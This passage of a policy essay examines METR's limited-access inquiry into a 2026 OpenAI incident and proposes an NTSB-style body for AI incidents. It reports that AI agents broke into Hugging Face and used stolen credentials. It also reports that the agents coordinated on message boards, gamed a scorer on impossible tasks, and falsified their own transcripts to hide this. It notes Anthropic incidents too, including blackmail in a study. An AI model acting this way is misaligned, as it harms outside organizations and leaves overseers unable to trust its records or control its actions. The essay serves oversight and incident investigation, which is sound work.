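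The first six questions closely resemble ones in METR's post. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It was a sensible question, since about a third of the test's tasks were impossible. But its answer was also the most likely to suit OpenAI, because replacing a flawed test is much easier than repairing a flawed model.

The inquiry left out three of the questions in METR's post: whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how the behavior arose in training and could be corrected. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies.

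Most of these exclusions protected OpenAI's conduct from examination. The June 27 alert, for example, fell within the agreed dates, but none of the seven questions covered the on-call staff's decision to let the test continue. The investigators could not assess whether OpenAI had been careless, though they could describe in detail how the agents had misbehaved.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13. It explained that a model had first gained administrator control of the shared software service on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. It did not let the investigators check whether a model had gained that control earlier. The dates also excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Nearly all the records the investigators received dated from July 7 or later,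 which narrowed the window further in practice.

There was a practical argument for a narrow inquiry. OpenAI was still investigating the breach, and three people could not have covered everything in a few days, though OpenAI had also chosen that time limit.

### Why the second and third visits mattered

OpenAI originally planned one visit of about two days. It then invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days.

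| Visit in 2026 | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | At first about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries; later about 200 more transcripts and the full 1.2 million entries | A draft without confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same transcripts and entries, with more time to study them | A clearer view of how agents reasoned about ethics, but much doubt about how well they had coordinated |
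| August 15–16 | 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had | A nearly complete collection, a chronology of the agents' joint projects, and the discovery of falsified records |

The investigators received the full message board late on the last day of the first visit. On August 3 they sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader data, but offered to continue without that data if they could state clearly what was missing. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying the broader data would take much longer to assemble.

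During the second visit, the investigators learned that OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how much this search had missed, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their collection. OpenAI found three more with a closer search. It then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the collection covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

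OpenAI gathered a new set of transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the main board, though it could have let the investigators publish with a warning. When the investigators repeated their test, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the probable author of another six. They concluded that they now had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

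The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified entries in their own transcripts. At first they also thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, referred to a stage of some large project. They later learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one of the main coordinators. A report published after the first two days would have been wrong about who was organizing the work.

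OpenAI deserves credit for giving the investigators more access, especially since its own test showed how incomplete its first selection had been. But the investigators had no right to return. They got better evidence because they found a way to measure what was missing and OpenAI then chose to provide it.

### What the investigators had to take on trust

The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search the company's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each set of data. They also could not rerun the prototype that had carried out most of the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to the prototype either.

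Their conclusions therefore rest on a mixture of things they checked and things OpenAI told them.

| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| The transcripts covered most of the activity on the board | The investigators' own test with random messages |
| OpenAI had not redacted the transcripts | OpenAI's assurance; the investigators noticed no sign of redaction |
| The main board carried at least 95 percent of the agents' forbidden messages on the shared service | OpenAI's estimate, which the investigators found plausible but did not check carefully |
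| OpenAI never meant to release the prototype | OpenAI's statement |
| Agents had not altered the message board | The investigators' judgment, after finding only failed attempts |

The last point is uncertain because agents could probably have edited or deleted messages on the board before OpenAI copied it on July 20. They had regained administrator access to the service that held it a day earlier. They had little reason to change anything, but the investigators had no transcripts from July 19, so they could not check whether the agents had tampered with the board.

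The automated search for falsified entries missed at least one case that the investigators knew about, involving the agent that had started the main board, so they expected the true share to be somewhat above 7 percent. As for subtler falsification, they thought an agent capable of hiding everything would probably have left some clumsier attempts behind. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out falsification good enough to escape notice.

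### Using one of the attackers to study the attack

The investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI's filters against hacking interfered with the analysis, as other companies' filters had at Hugging Face, until OpenAI supplied model versions without them. OpenAI also raised the investigators' processing limit tenfold over the three visits. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

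The Sol agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

Sol also tended to side with the attackers. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave the change a harmless-looking description. The Sol agent that summarized the incident did not make the deception clear. When the investigators had a second agent review the summary, it suggested that the first had overstated how worrying the behavior was, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

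Wijk and colleagues saw no specific evidence that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Another company's model might have been a useful check. They did not say whether OpenAI would have allowed one, and OpenAI might well have objected to letting a competitor's model read its models' private reasoning.

Haste also affected the record of the inquiry. During the first visit, the investigators checked 10 to 30 transcripts for several kinds of behavior. At the end of their list of these checks, they admit that there were others they "no longer recall", so nobody can repeat those checks.

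### Redactions, edits and tact

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the prototype. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report says so.

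This statement is valuable because readers can use it to identify the gaps, though they cannot tell from it whether the missing training details would have changed their view of the breach. Those details concern how the behavior arose, which the investigators were not allowed to study anyway.

OpenAI commented on four drafts between August 2 and August 24. In response, the investigators made corrections and edits to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Such comments can remove errors, and OpenAI's staff knew the systems far better than the three outside investigators did. But emphasis matters a lot when the parties agree on most of the facts and disagree about which ones are important. Readers cannot see which passages OpenAI's comments made more or less prominent.

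The investigators also acknowledged in a footnote that a harsh report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. METR also depends on good relations with these companies. Redaction rules would not remove this pressure. The investigators wrote that these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their substantive claims. Few investigators would volunteer this, and the admission makes the rest of the report easier to trust. It also shows that OpenAI had some influence over the report without having to ask for anything.

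### Too dependent, or too eager?

The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford and The New York Times questioned whether an inquiry on these terms could be independent. Commenters on an online forum objected to the small team, the narrow date range and the use of Sol. One wrote that no other industry would call the result independent. Another argued that the investigators should have withdrawn publicly if OpenAI refused to widen the scope.

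The critics are right to object to the word "independent". OpenAI had full control over the scope, control over most of the evidence and some control over publication, so this was an outside inquiry rather than an independent one. Wijk and colleagues describe their work more modestly as an attempt "to form an independent understanding", but "independent" also appears in their title, and people who read only the title could easily expect more independence than the inquiry had.

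The investigators still had reason to accept OpenAI's terms. They had some leverage, because OpenAI had already named METR and Redwood as reviewers. But if they had withdrawn after the first visit, the public would have had only OpenAI's account, which itself drew on their work. Their findings also contradicted OpenAI in places, which suggests the company did not control everything they wrote. When people complained about the scope, the investigators pointed to their report, which states what they had agreed not to examine. They also called the arrangement an "excellent precedent". That seems too generous for terms that left so much to OpenAI's goodwill, although inviting outsiders in while the company was still investigating was better than waiting until it had finished.

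The technology writer Jon Stokes made almost the opposite charge, that METR had found what it was looking for. Some features of the inquiry support him. METR had written questions about concealment and collaboration before it saw any evidence. The largest set of transcripts came only from agents that had used the message board, so it could not show how the tens of thousands of other agents had behaved. The investigators also feared that Sol had exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

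But the investigators also reported that they searched for subtle falsifications and found none. They saw no agent succeed in rewriting its earlier records, and little sign that agents were trying to deceive people, not just the scorer. Investigators who wanted only to confirm their fears would probably have put more emphasis on the agents' many attempts to rewrite records. Their expectations may have influenced which anecdotes they chose, but that does little to explain the 70,000 messages and files or the damage at Hugging Face.

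### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic also asked METR to investigate. Anthropic said its models had entered outside organizations' systems during hacking tests built by a single evaluation partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts before it disclosed three incidents in July. In August, before METR's inquiry began, staff assembling records for it found transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company reported no further cases as serious as the first four. That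 result has the same weakness as the work at OpenAI, since the company used its own model to judge the behavior of related models.

On September 9, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that provided for an eight-week window, compared with six days at OpenAI. If the window opened that day, it closed in early November. On December 5, METR's home page featured the OpenAI investigation and a later study of Anthropic's research, but no report on the four Claude incidents. The work may have started late, or a finished report may have been under review. Until METR publishes a report, readers have mainly Anthropic's word that only one of the four incidents involved misalignment.

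A separate case shows that an outside body can have its own interest in an incident. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside what the company called an independent report on the institute's website. The institute does not answer to Anthropic, but it had its own reasons to care whether people blamed the model or the test, because it had designed the test and deliberately left internet access on, a practice it has since ended.

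### Vetoes and redactions

METR published three other documents about Anthropic that autumn. They covered the company's assessments of future risk rather than an incident, but their terms are useful for comparison.

On October 20, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it altogether. The company did neither, and the reviewers made only small changes after its comments, without altering their conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge its argument but not check the evidence behind it. They expected the terms of future reviews to be different.

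A company's veto matters even when it isn't used, because the public sees only the reviews that the company doesn't block, and these could look more favorable than the full set. A reviewer who knows about the veto may also soften a criticism to get it published, though nothing suggests that this happened here.

METR had much deeper access at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and better terms in one respect, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR evaluators spent eleven weeks inside the company, doing the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. As at OpenAI, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the models.

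Anthropic could redact non-public information and did so extensively. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is believable, since the study was about what makes Anthropic's research faster, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

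METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to list important evidence it could and could not discuss.

| METR's work | Evidence | Company's power over publication | Use of that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, breach, August | About 1,300 transcripts, a message board, nine researchers | Redaction of non-public information | Limited quotations; removed training details |
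| Anthropic, misalignment risk, October | One internal report | Veto, and redaction of any part | None |
| Anthropic, research speed, November | Internal data, about 15 interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Removed most of the key evidence |

The study with the deepest access had most of its best evidence redacted, while the review with the strictest terms for METR had no redactions. A lightweight review contains few secrets for a company to protect, so a report without redactions may mean only that the reviewers saw little.

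Although Anthropic had redaction rights, METR still disagreed with it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the models was low but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

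Deep access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that in August the company publicly said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Privately, the company's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was not false, but it sounded more certain than the private one, and outsiders could not have known that without access.

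Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that none of this is real oversight. Dario Amodei had compared outside evaluators working inside AI companies, such as METR, to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot expel its regulator. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Free access to models is worth money, even if METR uses it only for research. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to a philanthropy whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, but concedes that part of this is a guess.

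METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are good evidence that it can criticize the company, but Anthropic can still withdraw its access. If METR has closer ties to Anthropic, that would be a reason to suspect it of being too hard on OpenAI, a direct competitor, rather than too soft. METR's staff began work inside Anthropic on August 12, three days before the last visit to OpenAI, so the same small organization was briefly examining both companies on terms that each had negotiated for itself.

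## What an independent investigation would require

METR could study incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only on terms it had negotiated with each company. Plane crash investigators in the United States do not have to negotiate, because Congress gave them access by law.

### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

The NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent in 1974 because a department that regulates transport may have to investigate its own mistakes. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's approval, and no more than three may belong to the same party. This independence has limits. In May 2025, President Trump dismissed the board's vice chair, whose term had not ended.

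An airline must notify the board immediately after an accident and preserve the wreckage and records until investigators take custody of them. Investigators can enter the site, copy records, test parts, and subpoena witnesses and documents. Their inquiry takes priority over those of other federal agencies unless the attorney general decides that the event was probably an intentional crime.

The board has about 400 employees, too few to know every aircraft in detail, so it uses what it calls the party system. It invites the manufacturer, the airline, the unions and others with relevant knowledge to send technical experts, who help its investigators establish the facts. The parties may not send lawyers or insurers, and they may not discuss the evidence publicly without permission. They can propose conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis.

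Manufacturers have a stake in the result, and RAND researchers warned of this conflict in a study for the board in the late 1990s. The board's main protection is its power to restrict or expel a party. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company publicly blamed the driver's inattention, though Tesla said it had withdrawn. In 2024, after Boeing executives told reporters about unpublished evidence concerning a panel that had blown out of a 737 in flight, the board stopped sharing its findings with Boeing and barred the company from questioning witnesses at a hearing. Both companies had started explaining an accident before the investigators finished. OpenAI did the same in July 2026, but it had no such agreement to break.

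The board publishes its factual reports, interview transcripts and test data in a public docket, usually before it announces a probable cause, so outsiders can check its reasoning. In a suit for damages, courts may use the investigators' factual reports but not the board's final report. Without that ban, the parties would have a strong reason to fight over the final report's wording.

The board cannot enforce its recommendations. It first called for automatic braking systems on trains around 1970, but Congress required them on many main lines only in 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people. Still, public recommendations from a trusted body are hard to ignore, and companies and agencies eventually adopt most of the board's.

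### Prevention and blame

Other countries separate safety from blame in a similar way. Annex 13 of the international aviation convention, maintained by the UN's civil aviation agency (ICAO), makes prevention the only purpose of an accident investigation. Under the annex, any proceeding about blame or liability should be separate. It also protects witness statements and cockpit recordings from other uses, unless an authority decides that the need for disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations. Prosecutors can still act on evidence they gather themselves, as they did against Rafaela Vasquez in Arizona.

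After the Hugging Face breach, the United States officials who could compel evidence were looking for wrongdoing, while the people studying causes needed OpenAI's permission. According to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve evidence and 42 attorneys general opened a broader inquiry. A state prosecutor has good reason to ask whether OpenAI broke the law, but much less reason to ask why its agents tried so hard to fool a scorer.

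Congress would have to adapt the aviation rule before applying it to AI, because the rule bars the use of investigators' reports in court only in suits for damages. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group that sued OpenAI in September wants an injunction against further intrusions and no money. A ban copied from aviation would leave an investigator's report usable in that case. That may be the right result, since an injunction also aims to prevent the next incident, but companies would then have a reason to contest the report.

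### Two other models

The Cyber Safety Review Board was the closest American precedent for an AI investigation body. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021 to review major cyberattacks. It was part of the Department of Homeland Security and had no subpoena power. Its members were government officials and security executives from private companies.

Its 2024 report on Microsoft shows that such a board can still be tough. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. The board blamed a series of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key, later realized it had no evidence for this, and left the statement uncorrected for months. Microsoft corrected it only after the board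 repeatedly asked whether it planned to. Nobody played that role when OpenAI left its sentence about its security team uncorrected.

The board's weaknesses were in its design. Its deputy chair worked at Google, a Microsoft competitor, and had to stand aside from the Microsoft review. Members from industry could hardly avoid such conflicts. Biden's order required the board to start with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies got into government networks through a company's software updates, but the board never published a review of it. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies. A single department could end the board's work because Congress had never established the board in law.

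England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body has strong legal protection for what witnesses tell it. It investigates risks to patients without assigning blame. A 2022 law lets it require people to provide information, but it must generally keep their statements and other unpublished evidence confidential. This "safe space" is meant to let a nurse admit a mistake without handing evidence to an employer or a lawyer. The High Court can order disclosure if justice requires it. Some patients' groups objected that families could be denied facts about their own relatives, which is a real drawback of any such protection. The body's future is also uncertain, because the government announced plans in 2025 to move it into the regulator that inspects hospitals.

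| Investigator | Power to compel evidence | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Yes | The board, within the law on secrets |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | No | The board and its department |
| England's health investigators | Yes | The investigators, who must protect witnesses' statements |
| METR at OpenAI | No | METR, but OpenAI could redact non-public information |

### Notice and preservation

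In a July post, METR listed questions that investigators should ask about an AI agent's misbehavior. Besides those that OpenAI accepted or excluded, they included which safeguards were active, whether the behavior appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would reliably address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR also described the access investigators would need. It has an interest in such investigations because it would be an obvious choice to conduct them, and in August it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, partly for studying incidents. Its requests therefore need support from problems that investigators have already encountered.

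An investigator first has to hear about the incident. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warned that companies may not report even the incidents they notice, and quoted an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had been "happening for a while". The Next Web reported that in September OpenAI asked Congress for a rule requiring written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. That trigger is sensible because it would have covered the agent that reached the internet in May, before anyone outside the company had suffered harm.

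Requiring developers to report incidents is not enough, because they may not know what their agents have done. Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI did. Outside researchers later found nearly 20,000 posts, which Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited in a September letter to OpenAI as evidence that the operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, had already proposed combining mandatory reports from organizations with voluntary ones and reports from journalists, watchdogs and the public. An investigation body could open a case based on any of these reports.

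The company must then keep the evidence. In early July, OpenAI cleared the agents' messages out of its shared software service when it thought it was repairing an outage. This was ordinary maintenance, but it could have destroyed the best record of how the agents first organized. Accident investigators faced a similar problem after the Boeing panel blew out. They found that the factory's security video of the relevant work had been overwritten, and Boeing could not produce a record of who had removed the panel.

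The evidence in an AI incident includes the exact model version, its instructions and tools, the scorer, the sandbox settings, and the logs. Without this evidence, even basic numbers can be uncertain. Liu reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, while METR's own investigators had written of tens of thousands. The lower figure may be a slip, but working out how common the behavior was requires the correct number.

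### Rerunning the model and tracing its training

Because OpenAI had withdrawn its prototype, nobody could test the rival explanations of the attack by experiment. METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations. They would need many runs, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. They could then change one condition at a time, for example by removing the message board while keeping the impossible tasks.

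A rerun cannot recreate the original event exactly, because hundreds of agents influenced one another and the outside systems have changed since July. The model might also detect that it was being tested and behave better, as Claude Opus 4 did in the blackmail study, so good behavior in a rerun would be weak evidence that the danger had gone.

Investigators can find out how the behavior arose only by examining training, and OpenAI excluded that question from the inquiry. METR asks to run AI classifiers over the training data, which could count how often a model had earned a reward after similar misconduct. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests ablation, which means retraining the model without part of the data to see whether the behavior changes. This would be very expensive for a large model, though investigators could repeat only the last stage of training or use a smaller model.

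Anthropic's retraining experiments explained the blackmail much more specifically than critics could from the transcripts, but Anthropic was studying its own product. An independent body would need to be able to order such an experiment, or at least repeat it.

### Staff, records and analysis

The logs don't show why OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after the June 27 alert. Investigators have to ask them what they saw, how many similar alerts they handled, and whether they thought they could stop a test. METR includes staff interviews in its list. Employees may be reluctant to answer if their employer arranges the interview and a prosecutor can read the notes, so the English safe space would be useful. Investigators should still check what people say against the records, since records contradicted Vasquez's account of her phones.

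Investigators also need records that the agents cannot change. Rein (2026) argues in the METR post *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that developers should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted and protect the systems that record them as critical security infrastructure. An aircraft's flight recorder gives investigators data that the crew did not write. The equivalent for AI would be separate records of the model's output, commands and network traffic, kept by different systems so that a false entry in one would conflict with the others. In the autumn, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks and found several new weaknesses.

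To avoid relying on one of the attackers for analysis, as METR did, an independent body could run open-weight models on its own machines. Using two models from different developers and sending their disagreements to a person would catch some errors. Two models can still share a bias, so people would also have to read a random sample of the logs.

### Appointment, funding and publication

An investigator who depends on a company's invitation, as METR did, has reason to be tactful. Public funding would help, whether from taxes or from a fee that every large developer must pay regardless of the findings. A law should also fix the investigators' terms of office and exclude people with a financial interest in the companies or their competitors.

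Rules about financial interests will not satisfy everyone. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on extinction risk from AI. Believing that AI is dangerous is a different kind of interest from owning shares in an AI company, but both could influence which explanation a person finds convincing. The NTSB limits how many of its members can belong to one political party, and there is no obvious equivalent for views on AI risk. An investigative body could include people who disagree about that risk and let them publish dissents.

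Finally, investigators need to decide what they publish, without giving the company the redaction rights and veto that METR accepted. A company should be able to ask to keep specific passages confidential, but someone else should rule on the request, and the investigators should identify in the report what is missing.

### Proposals for an investigation body

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a national safety board for algorithms in 2016. He wanted independent oversight of plans for important systems, continuous monitoring, and investigation after failures. The proposal was broad because he was concerned with algorithms in areas such as finance and medicine. A board that both reviewed plans and investigated failures might have to investigate systems it had already approved. Congress tried to remove this conflict from the National Transportation Safety Board in 1974.

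In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI made a narrower proposal in The Guardian. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their complaint that no agency had "both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the breach and OpenAI's conduct. They want a federal body modeled on the NTSB that can compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved, and bring in experts such as METR. Investigations would begin only when clear triggers were met and would be limited to the incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority to spare companies several similar inquiries.

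This would supply most of what the OpenAI inquiry lacked, including power over the on-call staff's records. But if an investigation required deaths or massive damage, like most categories in California's law, the body could not have investigated the Hugging Face breach. Keeping each inquiry "bound to the incident" could also exclude important warnings, which Turner's research on disasters suggests may come months earlier. Investigators would need to trace the causes back into training and earlier alerts, even if these predated the attack.

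Others prefer to use existing institutions. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, asked Congress to obtain OpenAI's incident reports and find out what happened after Hugging Face shut out the agents and before OpenAI discovered them. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on September 30, but its chairman, Josh Hawley, said Sam Altman had declined his invitation. Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had actually done. He could describe in detail how the agents tried to hide their cheating, but METR knew about these attempts only because OpenAI had given METR's staff access. Congress can issue subpoenas, but a committee has little technical staff and its members have to run for reelection.

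The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in 2026, calls for auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, Reuters reported in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Their audits would be useful but would not replace an investigation, because they would check whether a company's safeguards are adequate rather than reconstruct a particular event. In September Representative Ro Khanna called for a new federal agency in a wider plan that included certifying new models and criminal penalties for companies, according to Semafor. An agency that both certified models and investigated incidents would have the same conflict as Shneiderman's board.

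The most direct successor to the Cyber Safety Review Board was proposed in November. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes legislation that would create such a board and add safeguards for AI agents used by the federal government. A board established by Congress would be harder to abolish than its predecessor, but it would repeat the older board's main weaknesses if it could not compel companies to provide evidence or if it drew its members from their competitors.

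Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wants outside evaluators in place before anything goes wrong. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo is working to become such an evaluator. It is right about the timing, since most of the attackers ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. But an evaluator working at the company in June might have missed the same alert that its staff missed, so somebody else should investigate afterward.

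### Objections

Companies can fairly object that investigators would see their trade secrets. The NTSB also handles manufacturers' designs, and the law generally protects those secrets while allowing disclosure when public safety requires it. This precedent answers the objection to access but is less helpful on publication, because the details of how a developer trained a model may be what best explains its behavior and also what a competitor would most value. Readers would sometimes have to trust investigators who had seen more than they could publish, but those investigators would at least not depend on the company's goodwill.

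Security is a more serious objection. A copy of a powerful model on an investigator's computers would give thieves another target, and small organizations do attract them. METR reported that attackers stole a key giving access to public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Investigators could run the model on the developer's premises while controlling the experiment and keeping their own records. They would still rely on the developer's machines, and I would be surprised if any arrangement removed that dependence entirely.

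Few people can do this work, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. The party system would partly solve this by letting a small body borrow the developer's engineers while its own staff directed the work and wrote the analysis. Those staff would still need enough expertise to notice when the engineers were steering the investigation. Hiring them will remain difficult for the next few years, which is a reason to investigate only a handful of incidents, but to do so thoroughly.

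METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash, and in that time an AI developer would probably replace its model several times. But the NTSB published preliminary facts about Tempe within about two months, and METR suggests narrower early inquiries so that some findings about AI incidents also come out sooner. Late findings can still be useful if newer models share the older one's training methods. Even early findings will come after the first political responses, since politicians introduced bills within two days of OpenAI's first statement.

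Timothy Laseter's worry that companies will hide what they expect to be punished for also applies to investigations. Aviation addresses this for minor cases by letting pilots report their mistakes to a program run by NASA, which cannot punish them. The aviation regulator also generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) looked for similar lessons in nine safety-critical industries. Protecting honest reports and penalizing concealment would probably encourage AI companies to come forward too. It would have less effect on a company that avoids looking for problems, because that company would have nothing to conceal. Investigators could make this less tempting by checking a sample of logs themselves.

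Capture, in which investigators come to share the outlook of the companies they examine, is a permanent risk. *METR DFIR Role*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, attacked METR's plan to place incident investigators inside AI companies, and its headline compared them to a Boeing lobbyist with an NTSB badge. The comparison is unfair to METR, which has published findings that embarrassed both OpenAI and Anthropic. The criticism of the arrangement is stronger, because the company provides the investigators' workspace and data and decides whether they can stay. The NTSB also works closely with Boeing, but Boeing can be expelled from an investigation and has no power to expel the NTSB. A legal right of access would reduce the risk of capture, though investigators would still come from the same small profession as the people they question.

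The last objection is that researchers have no agreed theory of why models misbehave. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, makes a version of it herself in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She calls the science of losing control of AI young and writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She worries that talk of auditing and verifying has got ahead of the science. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* adds that when researchers have looked closely at alarming behavior, they have mostly found benign explanations. If an official body announced a cause too early, it could give a guess more authority than it deserved.

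This objection applies to confident findings about causes, but not to investigating. People needed records, not a theory, to settle much of what they disputed about the Hugging Face breach, such as when OpenAI knew and what the agents were looking for. Investigators can also rule out some explanations before they can establish one, and the data they publish would let other researchers test the remaining ones. Where the cause remains unknown, investigators should say so, because a remedy based on a guess can fail, as the modifications after the first Comet crash did.
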